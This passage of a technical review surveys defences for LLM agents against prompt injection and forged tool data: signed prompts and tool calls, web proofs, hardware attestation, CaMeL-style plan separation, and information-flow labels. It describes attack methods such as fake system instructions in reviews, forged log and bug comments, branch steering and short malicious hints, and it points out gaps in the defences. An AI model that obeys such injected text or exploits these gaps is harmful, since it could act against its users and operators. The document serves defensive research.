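*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that wraps each user message and tool response in tags and adds a value computed from its origin, content and metadata. The framework can recompute these values before the model reads the context and reject anything that has changed. The paper calls the result an authenticated prompt and compares it to signing requests with HMAC, but it calls the value a hash. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so the scheme authenticates nothing unless the calculation includes a secret key. The values in the paper's examples are also only eight hexadecimal digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities,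 far fewer than a normal MAC. The paper reports no measurements of how well the scheme works.

In Peh's more exact system, the application wraps each segment of the prompt in a "fence" labelled with the segment's type, source, trust level and signing time. The signature covers both the content and these labels, so an attacker cannot change "untrusted" to "trusted" without invalidating it. A separate program, the gateway, checks all the fences and rejects the whole prompt if any of them fails. As a result, anyone who can put a fake fence in a restaurant review can stop the agent from processing the other reviews, a problem Peh leaves out of scope. The published checking procedure verifies the signature but does not check the timestamp's age, so it would accept an old fence.

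Peh tested the system by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews, some of which ended with a fake system instruction to give a rating of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, and with fences none did. The signatures probably had little to do with this. The fenced prompts also included six security rules for ignoring instructions in untrusted text, and Peh did not test the same rules and labels without signatures. Peh also did not adapt the attacks to the defence. The result is good evidence that labels and clear rules stopped one simple attack on two models from 2025, but the only evidence about the signatures is that the gateway rejected a single forged fence.

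Both systems sign text that has already reached the application. If an outsider has put a fake line in the backup log, the application will sign it along with everything else. The signature prevents later changes and keeps a stranger's text from being treated as the developer's instructions, but it cannot show whether the backup program wrote the line.

Two other proposals sign what the agent sends to its tools. In AttestMCP, the MAC on a tool call is

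$$\sigma = \text{HMAC}(K_{\text{session}},\ s \,\|\, t \,\|\, \text{hash}(\text{args}))$$

where $s$ is the session, $t$ is the tool and args are the arguments of the call. This stops a malicious tool server from sending a call in the agent's name. It doesn't stop a forged log record from persuading the agent to make a harmful call, because that call goes through the agent's own software and gets a valid MAC. Maloyan says so plainly, and relies for that case on a table of permitted calls that the software fixes before it reads any outside text.

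A package of six mechanisms that included AttestMCP lowered the average success rate of attacks from 53.7 to 12.4 percent on 847 test scenarios with three models from 2024. We can't tell from this combined figure how much the MACs contributed, but the permission table probably mattered more, given Maloyan's own account of what a MAC can do.

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, sign a manifest for each tool call. The manifest contains the visible request, details such as the chosen tool and its permitted scope, and a timestamp. Code compares it with a written policy before signing it, using a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. More code verifies the signature before the tool runs and adds the manifest to a log that exposes later changes. Jamshidi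 and colleagues bound the probability of a successful attack on this process by

$$P_{\text{attack}} \le 2^{-\lambda} + \frac{\epsilon}{T_{\text{epoch}}} + 2^{-\kappa}$$

The first and last terms cover forged signatures and failures of the hash function, and are tiny for the usual settings of $\lambda$ and $\kappa$. The middle term covers replays, where $T_{\text{epoch}}$ is how long a manifest stays valid and $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty from clock errors and delays. This term shrinks as the validity period grows, even though a longer period gives an attacker more time to reuse a genuine manifest. It seems to describe only manifests that the software accepts shortly after they expire. To stop replays within the validity period, the software also has to remember which manifests it has accepted.

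In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected more than 98.7 percent of those that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy. A check that follows fixed rules should reject all of them, so any that it accepted would need explaining.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) covers the earlier decision of which tool servers an agent should use at all. The server publishes a short signed document stating who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first tool call, the agent's software checks that the signature is valid, that the signer is trusted to approve that level of sensitivity, and that the signer's key has not expired. It also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server. The signed document proves that someone the company trusts has approved the server, whereas an encrypted web connection proves only that the software has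 reached the address it requested, which an attacker may own.

Metere had a small language model invent forged documents, and the software rejected all 14,378 distinct ones. As Metere points out, the model's skill made no difference because the model had no signing key. A more useful set of tests showed that an early version would have accepted a genuine document copied to a different server. The signed document can now list the addresses where it is valid. None of this covers what an approved server sends back, which Metere leaves to other defences.

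| Proposal | What carries the signature or MAC | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2AS | User messages and tool responses, on arrival | The agent's software | The agent's software |
| Prompt Fencing | Each segment of the prompt, with its labels | The application | A gateway in front of the model |
| AttestMCP | Each tool call | The agent's software | Code in front of the tool |
| Signed manifests | A description of each tool call | Policy code with a protected key | Code in front of the tool |
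| Attested servers | A description of the tool server | An organisation the company trusts | The agent's software |

None of the five has programs sign their own logs or error reports, as the backup program does in the example. The first two sign too late to detect a forgery that is already in the record, and the other three sign something else. Still, their measurements show that signing at the source would take little time. Peh's unoptimised code took 2.24 milliseconds to sign and check two fences, about 0.04 percent of the total request time. AttestMCP added less than 0.1 milliseconds per call for arguments of up to 4,096 bytes, and Jamshidi and colleagues report at most 9.4 milliseconds to verify a manifest on small devices.

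### Proving what a web service returned

Most web services do not sign their replies, and an agent's developer cannot make them start. They do use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, which proves to the agent's software that it is talking to GitHub, for example. But the proof works only for that software. Both ends of the connection share the keys that protect the data, so the agent's software could invent a reply afterwards and encrypt it just as GitHub would. A second agent that receives the reply therefore has no way to check that it came from GitHub.

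*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called Web Proofs to solve this problem. The agent's software sets up the TLS connection with a third party, the notary. Neither can complete the connection alone, but only the agent's software can read the data. To the web service, it looks like any other connection. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the exact contents of the exchange without revealing them. The agent's software can then show someone else the relevant parts of the exchange while hiding others, such as its password. That person uses the notary's signature to check that those parts belong to an exchange with GitHub.

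Grigor and colleagues designed their system to guard against a different forger: whoever runs the agent, who could swap the model or invent its decisions. They assume that the web services behave correctly. For forged program output, the technique is most useful when one agent passes a record to another. The second agent could confirm that GitHub really returned the discussion, but a stranger's comment in that discussion would be part of the genuine reply.

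This takes far longer than an ordinary signature. The table gives the average time for one short exchange with a model's web service. The second column shows the alternative, a proxy in secure hardware that relays the exchange and signs a record of it.

| Service | Direct | Hardware proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
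| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times the direct call, but by the 32nd message it was above that for four of the five services. The delay grows because each request to a model repeats the whole conversation. A request for a log doesn't include that history, so the first message's extra delay of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds is probably a better guide to tool results.

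Size may be a bigger problem for logs. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues used accepts 16 kilobytes of incoming data per session, and their own notaries accepted 64. A busy server can produce much more than that in a minute. The scheme also doesn't prevent replays, so someone could present an old but genuine reply as new. Everyone who relies on the proofs also has to trust the notary, because anyone who stole its signing key could forge exchanges with any service.

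The hardware proxy is faster than Web Proofs but can read everything that passes through it. Grigor and colleagues built a demonstration trading agent that used the proxy for public market prices and Web Proofs for the model's decisions, which involved a secret password. Error logs often contain customers' data and passwords, so many companies would want to use Web Proofs despite the slower speed.

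### Records signed inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that keeps the data inside it encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source project that uses this technology to produce records of an agent's tool calls. Every call passes through code in the protected area, which applies a written policy to allow the call, block it or remove part of the data. The code then signs a record of the tools that ran and the decision on each. An auditor can check the record against the processor manufacturer's public keys without trusting the company that runs the agent.

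Such a record would show that the agent in the pull request attack never fetched the code, but so would an ordinary list kept by the agent's software. The hardware helps when the person reading the list doesn't trust whoever kept it.

The records do not yet cover the tool server's response, which Siddique lists as later work, so they prove that the agent called the backup server but not what the server answered. The hardware can also be compromised. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers with physical access to fully updated machines extracted the attestation keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with those keys could sign false records.

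### What is signed today

Signing works most smoothly when the same company signs and checks. When a Claude model reasons before it answers, Anthropic signs the block of reasoning. On the next turn, the developer's software sends the block back with the rest of the conversation, and Anthropic's servers verify that Claude wrote it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports the same arrangement at Google, where Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. Google's signatures also cover the model's requests to use tools. Outsiders cannot independently verify either company's signatures.

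These signatures stop a developer's software, or someone who has tampered with it, from putting invented text where the model's own reasoning belongs. But they offer no protection against the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied, because that text sits in a user's message or a tool result, where there is no signature to check. They also don't cover what a tool returned to the model, only what the model wrote.

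Two protocols from Google use signatures between companies. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find and message one another, each agent has a card describing what it can do, and its publisher can sign the card. Grigor and colleagues object that credentials of this kind rely on the agent's operator being honest and do not tie the description to what the agent does. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user signs a mandate stating what an agent may buy, so that a merchant can confirm the user's permission. These signatures show who published an agent and what a user allowed, but they do not protect logs or error reports.

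The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that carries most tool results, appears not to sign them. Its July 2026 version requires every result to include a field indicating whether it is complete or needs more input. Siddique's account of that release describes stricter rules for who may call a tool and better tracing of requests, but no signatures on results. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and revised in August, proposes adding them. It would wrap existing MCP messages in signed envelopes and protect them against replay without changing the core protocol. Because those messages include tool results, this is the MCP proposal closest to the signed log record. However, the tool server would sign the result, and that server may not be the program that wrote the log.

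*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), warns about systems in which one agent accepts another's output without verifying it. The agency recommends signing and verifying messages, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

The July release also makes some designs harder to use. It removed the opening exchange between agent and server and the session identifier that exchange produced. AttestMCP sets its key during the exchange and includes the session in every MAC, so it would now have to set up its own sessions.

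### Keys, old logs and rewritten text

The agent's software needs to know which key belongs to which program. It cannot learn this from the message, because a forger would include their own key, so somebody has to install the right keys beforehand. With MACs, 50 services and 20 agents could need 1,000 shared secrets, one for each combination of service and agent. With digital signatures, the services need 50 key pairs, and each agent's software keeps a list of 50 public keys. Someone must still maintain that list and remove a public key if its matching private key is stolen. Metere leaves the choice of trusted keys to each company and lists early withdrawal of signed documents as future work.

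The program that signs also has to keep its key private. A hardware security module stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the program can still use the module to sign forged messages. Some programs cannot keep a key private at all. A signing key in the browser code that reports crashes to Sentry would be as public as the DSN, so signatures could not distinguish genuine crash reports from forged ones.

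Many older routers, industrial machines and business programs cannot sign the lines of text they write, and their owners may have no way to update them. Many such devices use a format called syslog, which has had a standard for signing messages since 2010, but the device has to support that standard. The usual alternative is a collector, a program that gathers logs from many machines and could sign each line as it arrives. Its signature would protect the line in storage and on the way to the agent, but the collector would also sign a forged line if an attacker could send it one.

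A signature also fails if anything changes the text, and programs constantly change text for good reasons. Some changes are trivial, such as reordering the fields in a JSON record, which changes the hash but not the meaning. Peh, Metere, and Jamshidi and colleagues all handle this by converting a record to one standard form before signing or checking it.

A tool may also make larger changes, such as shortening a long log, removing passwords, or turning GitHub's structured records into readable text with bold names. If the software verifies the original and then makes these changes itself, no assurance is lost, provided the software is correct. If another company's server makes them first, the original signature no longer matches and the agent has to trust that server for the contents. Signing each field separately would let a server leave out some fields without invalidating the signatures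 on the rest, but it would not help with summaries. When a model condenses a hundred log records into a paragraph, no signature from the backup program can cover the new text. The software could sign the paragraph to show which model wrote it, but that signature would not show whether the paragraph reflects the records.

Companies would also have to handle a mix of signed and unsigned records for years. An agent that rejected every unsigned record would immediately lose most of its information, but if it accepted them, a forger could leave out the signature. A company could require signatures only from sources that have started signing. An attacker would then need a valid MAC to forge a backup failure warning from one of those sources, but could attribute the same warning to an old storage device that has never signed anything.

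## The case for a separate control channel

With both training and signing, the same model reads outside text and decides what to do about it. Supporters of a separate control channel expect models to keep misreading outside text, so they design agents in which the part that chooses actions never reads it.

Parameterised queries solved SQL injection by ensuring that a visitor's input can never become part of the command. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies the same idea to agents by requiring that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, have no way to trigger a harmful action.

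If the planner never reads an attacker's text, rewording that text cannot change the plan, so the protection does not depend on how well the model resists persuasion. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will search for the other 1 percent.

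### Plan-then-execute

In the simplest design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the software then allows only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. A stranger who hides instructions in a calendar invitation cannot add a step or change the recipient. But the model reads the calendar before it writes the email, so the stranger may still control the email's contents.

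A plan gives less protection when it leaves more unspecified. Suppose a file-tidying assistant's plan says only that it will use a search command and a move command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a malicious file could still get the assistant to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. The plan could name the exact files and folders, but Choi and colleagues note that the agent could then no longer adapt to what it finds.

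### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed a stricter separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and cannot call tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, sits between them. It stores each piece of outside text under a name and shows the privileged model only the name.

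If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the reply as $VAR2 and reports that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model, which has received none of the email's text, instructs the controller to display $VAR2.

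Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that an attacker can also change the data the agent uses without changing its plan. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The quarantined model has to extract the document's name and Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model, which sees only a variable name, will send the document there.

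### How CaMeL runs a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to fix this flaw. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where capabilities are tags on each value that record where it came from and who may read it.

Suppose the user writes, "Find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting." The privileged model turns this into a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly as follows:

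```
message = fetch_last_email()
bob     = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", message, type=Address)
send(to=bob, text="See you at tomorrow's meeting.")
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line.

| Line | What happens | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email tool returns the message | Tags the message as outside text |
| 2 | The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address | Confirms that the reply is an address and tags it as derived from the message |
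| 3 | The program tries to send the reminder | Checks the address against the policy for sending email |

The policy in Willison's account of this example lets the agent fetch email freely but send it only to trusted recipients. The reminder goes out if the address belongs to a known contact; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it. An attacker who tricks the quarantined model into returning a different address gains little, because the tag still shows that the address came from an email, and the policy applies whatever the model returns. But if the attacker got the model to return another trusted contact's address, a policy this simple would let the reminder go to the wrong colleague without asking for approval.

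This design could also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer, and the company that provides the privileged model would never see the email.

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the user gets many approval requests and may start accepting all of them. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, partly because of this burden.

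### Results on office tasks

CaMeL's own paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated office, but this is truer of blocking attacks than of completing ordinary tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed about 35 percent of the tasks in the original paper, apparently with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Hu, Jacob and colleagues reran CaMeL with that model, they cut the privileged model's attempts at each program from ten to three and got 30.9 percent. With no defence, the same model completed 61.9 percent.

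*SecureClaw* (2026), *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) also reran CaMeL with its policies enabled, and *Kairos* tried several models.

| Rerun | Part of AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | All | 30.9% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | All | 29.9% | 0% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 37.5% | 0% |
| *Kairos*, one model | All | 38.0% | 0.2% |
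| *Kairos*, another model | All | 40.4% | 0.4% |

These attacks are mostly instruction injections, which GPT-5.2 resisted almost completely in Choi and colleagues' tests, even with no added defence. On this benchmark, then, CaMeL improves little on a well-trained model's score and loses a large share of the useful work. Its main advantage, which tests with a fixed set of attacks cannot measure, is that an attacker who invents a better injection still cannot add a step to the program.

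The policies, rather than the separation of the two models, may cause much of the lost work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 completed about twice as many banking tasks with the policies off, although some attacks then succeeded. That comparison used 16 tasks run three times each, so its margin of error is wide.

### Why debugging resists a fixed plan

These designs suit office requests because the request usually implies the steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. In debugging, however, the steps depend on what the log shows, so a model that hasn't read the log cannot write them down in advance. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed and to fix it. If the log shows a full disk, the agent should find out what filled it. If the log shows a refused password,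 the agent should check the account settings instead. And if the disk is full of crash reports, the agent should investigate a different program.

The planner could try to cover every possibility. If each step can turn out in $b$ ways and the repair takes $n$ steps, a complete plan has up to

$$b^n$$

paths. Five outcomes per step and six steps already give 15,625. Real plans can be much shorter because many paths share the same steps, but they still grow quickly.

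In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of such plans by adapting CaMeL to agents that click and type on an ordinary computer screen. Their planner never sees the screen, so it writes one long program with a branch for each thing the screen might show. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is there, and the interpreter picks the matching branch.

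| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of each computer-use plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never reaches.

Foerster and colleagues say the design retains up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without the defence. With a plan written in advance, the agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28 percent) on the first. A user would get the higher rate only with a reliable way to pick out the successful attempt. The planner's skill mattered more than that of the model that looked at the screen, so stronger planners should raise both rates.

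This is better than many people expected, but it may not carry over to debugging. Much of what the planner had to anticipate was routine, such as cookie banners and failed clicks, and Foerster and colleagues wrote instructions for handling it into the system prompt. Nobody can write such instructions for a fault that no one has seen before.

Hu and colleagues tested agents on 232 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems from open-source projects, and treated the bug reports as untrusted. An undefended agent built on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs, but 97 percent of attacks on it succeeded. When the privileged agent could receive nothing from the reports, it fixed none of the bugs. This is an extreme version of the design, since nobody could be expected to fix a bug without a description of it. The result shows that some information from the reports must reach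 the privileged agent, but not how much.

### When the quarantined model is wrong

The data that does cross to the privileged model may be false. In the forged bug comment, the agent has to know who recommended the fix. If a quarantined model reads the discussion, it can misidentify the author, as the models that Choi and colleagues tested did. The privileged model would receive the false answer "a maintainer" and use it in a sound plan. When Choi and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, forgeries got through in this way.

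Requiring an answer in a strict format does not make it true. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pass a user's requirements to one another. The first agent copied each requirement word for word and added a rule that code could check, whose settings each had a fixed list of allowed values. Code then signed the result and checked the final decision against it. The researchers added one adversarial line before the first agent extracted the requirements, and counted how often the system committed to a decision that broke one.

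| Model | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every bad decision under this attack, the list of requirements was already wrong before the code signed it. These are small models, and larger ones would probably extract the requirements more accurately, but the checking code still could not detect an error. Chen and colleagues then tested extra checks on the extraction step. The checks stopped all the attacks, which used fixed templates, but also refused 11 to 46 percent of legitimate requests.

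For records with fields, the program can avoid the problem by not using a model to read the author's name. In outline:

```
comments = fetch_comments(bug)
trusted  = those comments whose role field is "maintainer"
fix      = ask_quarantined("the recommended command", trusted)
```

The second line is ordinary code that reads GitHub's fields by fixed rules. It finds one comment by passerby42 with the role "none" and discards it, including the text inside that impersonates a maintainer. This may be the best argument for using the control channel against data forgery, because a planner that writes code can leave it to a parser to determine who wrote a comment. The approach requires a tool that returns fields, and many tools return plain text. It also doesn't stop a forged Sentry report, because the sender fills in most of the fields.

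### Letting only fixed choices through

Willison's 2023 proposal allowed one exception to the ban on outside text. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it on. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built whole agents around this exception in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). Only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list may pass to the privileged side, since none of these can contain an instruction.

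In their bug-fixing agent, a quarantined agent reads the bug report, picks one of about 50 categories of bug, such as "race condition" or "type error", and lists suspicious parts of the code by file number and line number. A planner uses this list and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge with access to the original report compares the plans but can return only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then makes the repair.

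| Agent | Tasks completed, before and after | Attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no performance, because a product rating or a time slot fits into a number or a list. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the ordinary-language detail in bug reports. Its 45 percent success rate was still far above the zero that Hu and colleagues measured when nothing could cross.

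The attacks in these tests tried to give the agent a new task, such as creating an extra file. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead the privileged agent with false values, but they leave this kind of deception out of scope. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 50 categories carries fewer than six. This severely limits what an attacker can say. But if the agent deletes old backups whenever the answer to "Is the disk full?" is yes, a forger can trigger the deletion by falsifying that one answer.

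Foerster and colleagues demonstrated such an attack, which they called branch steering. Under a typical plan, the agent closes any cookie banner it finds on a web page. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, the quarantined model identified it as one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Comparing the model's output with the page's code caught only some versions of the trick.

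*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes that the planner ask the user whenever only an untrusted observation can settle a condition in the plan. This is sensible for a purchase or a bank transfer with one or two such conditions. In debugging, almost every condition depends on the log, so the planner would have to ask about almost all of them, and a developer who could answer would have little need for the agent.

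### Short hints

Hu and colleagues relax the separation further. In their design, an explore agent reads everything but cannot act, and a safe agent acts but cannot read the bug report. At each step the explore agent sees what the safe agent has done and may send it a hint of at most 100 characters. A separate check blocks hints that look like injections. The design doesn't need a plan, so the safe agent can change direction as it learns more. None of the standard attacks succeeded, and the system fixed 62.5 percent of the bugs, about the same as the undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost.

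The protection relies on the observation that it takes a long text to talk a strong current model into something harmful. To test this, Hu and colleagues optimised short malicious hints and added text to the bug reports that made the explore agent pass the hints on. The explore agent obeyed every time, yet the safe agent carried out the harmful action in only 11 of 232 cases (4.7 percent). When they reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never worked. That is a good result, but it lacks the guarantee that made a separate channel attractive. A false statement can also be much shorter than a persuasive argument; for example, "Maintainer says the fix is in package X" is well under 100 characters.

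Both repair experiments also gave the agent a reliable way to check what it was told. The safe agent in Hu and colleagues' design could read the code, run it and see the output, which the researchers treated as trusted. The agent often checked hints against the code before acting on them. An agent investigating a Sentry report or a server log may have no such check.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents for particular jobs, since they doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models. For the failed backup, a developer could restrict the agent, once it has read the log, to a short list of repairs, such as restarting the service or clearing temporary files. A forged line could then cause a needless restart, but it could not make the agent install a stranger's package. However, the agent could not fix faults that the developer had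 not foreseen.

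## The case for source labels enforced by ordinary code

An agent investigating a fault has to read outside text, so supporters of source labels would let it read anything. Code outside the model would record where each piece of data came from, keep that record attached as the data moves, and block consequential actions that depend on data from outsiders.

Microsoft researchers have built such a system. The company describes the method as deterministic because the same labels and policy always lead to the same decision, however an attacker words a forgery.

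### How labels combine

The method is called information-flow control. It dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists wanted to keep secret and public data apart on shared machines. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave it a mathematical form. Every item has a label, the labels are ordered by secrecy, and information may move only towards more secret labels. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the order to protect data from corruption, so that information may move only from more trusted places to less trusted ones. Under one of Biba's rules, the low-water mark, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust.

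Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this theory to agents. The simplest version has two labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but not the reverse. When code combines several pieces of data, the result takes the least trusted label among them. This operation is called a join, with the symbol $\sqcup$:

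$$T \sqcup T = T \qquad T \sqcup U = U \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

A summary of nine trusted records and one untrusted record is therefore untrusted.

A label can also list everyone who may have written the data. The join then merges the lists, so anything the agent derives from both a maintainer's comment and the stranger's comment has the label

$$\{\text{maintainer}\} \sqcup \{\text{passerby42}\} = \{\text{maintainer},\ \text{passerby42}\}$$

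For secrecy, the label lists who may read the data, and the join keeps only the readers that both lists share.

Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against a policy. For a consequential action, such as a payment, Costa and colleagues' basic policy requires that

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call tool $f$, and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments. One untrusted argument is enough to stop the call. A second policy lets the agent send data only to people who may read it. On its own, this second policy would not stop a forgery from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal and to whom.

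### One error event

Suppose a visitor's browser sends an error report to a crash-reporting service, and the service's own clock adds the time of arrival. The tool returns the event with a label on each field:

```
received:  02:14:07                         trusted
message:   (an error, followed by advice    untrusted
            to run a diagnostic command)
```

The developer has asked the agent to find the cause and fix it. If the code knows which fields each action depends on, it can decide as follows.

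| Proposed action | What it depends on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search the deployment history for changes just before 02:14 | Time | Allow |
| Go back to the version that ran before 02:14 | Time | Allow |
| Show the message to the developer | Message | Allow, because this changes nothing |
| File a ticket that quotes the message | Message, but only for the ticket's text | Allow, if the policy accepts outside text in tickets |
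| Run the command in the message | Message | Block, or ask the developer |
| Go back to the earlier version if the message mentions payments | Both | Block, or ask the developer |

In the last row, the time is trusted and the message is not, so the combination is untrusted.

The second row has a gap because the sender chose when to send the event, even though the service wrote the time. An outsider who wanted to undo a security update could send a fake crash report just after the update went live. The label on the time would be correct, and the code would still let the agent remove the update. A careful policy for such an action would also treat the event's arrival as something an outsider controls.

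Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee has a similar limit. It covers secrets that the agent copies directly, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. They thought a rule covering both would be too restrictive for practical use.

The table also assumes that the code can trace each action to the field that led to it. If one model reads the whole event and then proposes a search, the code cannot determine whether the time or the message prompted it. To be safe, the code has to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in the context, so even the harmless search in the first row counts as untrusted.

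### How FIDES hides outside text

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, deals with this by keeping some of the data out of the model's context. Like CaMeL, it stores external text in variables, but it hides only the fields that would make the context less trusted. The model still reads the rest and can change its plan as it goes.

For the error event, FIDES would compare each field's label with the context's label, which starts out trusted. The time passes and stays visible, but the code moves the message into storage and puts a variable name in its place. The model can then search the deployment history for changes before 02:14, and the call passes the check because no outside text has entered the context.

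The model can also use the message without reading it. To file a ticket, it gives the variable's name as the ticket's text, and the code fills in the real message just before the call. Each argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for an outgoing message while accepting untrusted text in the body.

If the task depends on what the message contains, the main model can query a quarantined model, and the answer goes into a new variable with the message's label. The main model can also read a variable directly, but this lowers the label of the context, and the code may then block later actions.

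FIDES could also protect against the forged bug comment. GitHub's author and role fields would stay visible, while the body, including the fake maintainer's comment, would be hidden in a variable. The main model would see only one comment by passerby42, who has no role in the project. To apply a real maintainer's fix, the agent would need a comment's text, and the code could use the lists of writers to permit commands only from comments written entirely by maintainers. Costa and colleagues did not test such an attack, and the protection requires a tool that returns separate fields with correct labels.

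They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated office, with GPT-4o, and compared it with an ordinary agent that puts every tool result straight into its context. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the share of ordinary tasks completed in each of the four settings.

| Agent | Attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
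| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack on both agents. Without them, hiding text in variables prevented most attacks but not all, because the model could open a variable and obey what it found. Hiding text mainly helped the agent complete tasks while the checks were on. Under the same policies, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

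Two choices in the experiment make the zero look better than it is. AgentDojo has no source labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This guaranteed that the labels covered every attack, whereas a company has to guess where attackers will write. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had recorded as successful, including ones that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. A developer who received a false account of a crash might still count such an attack as a success.

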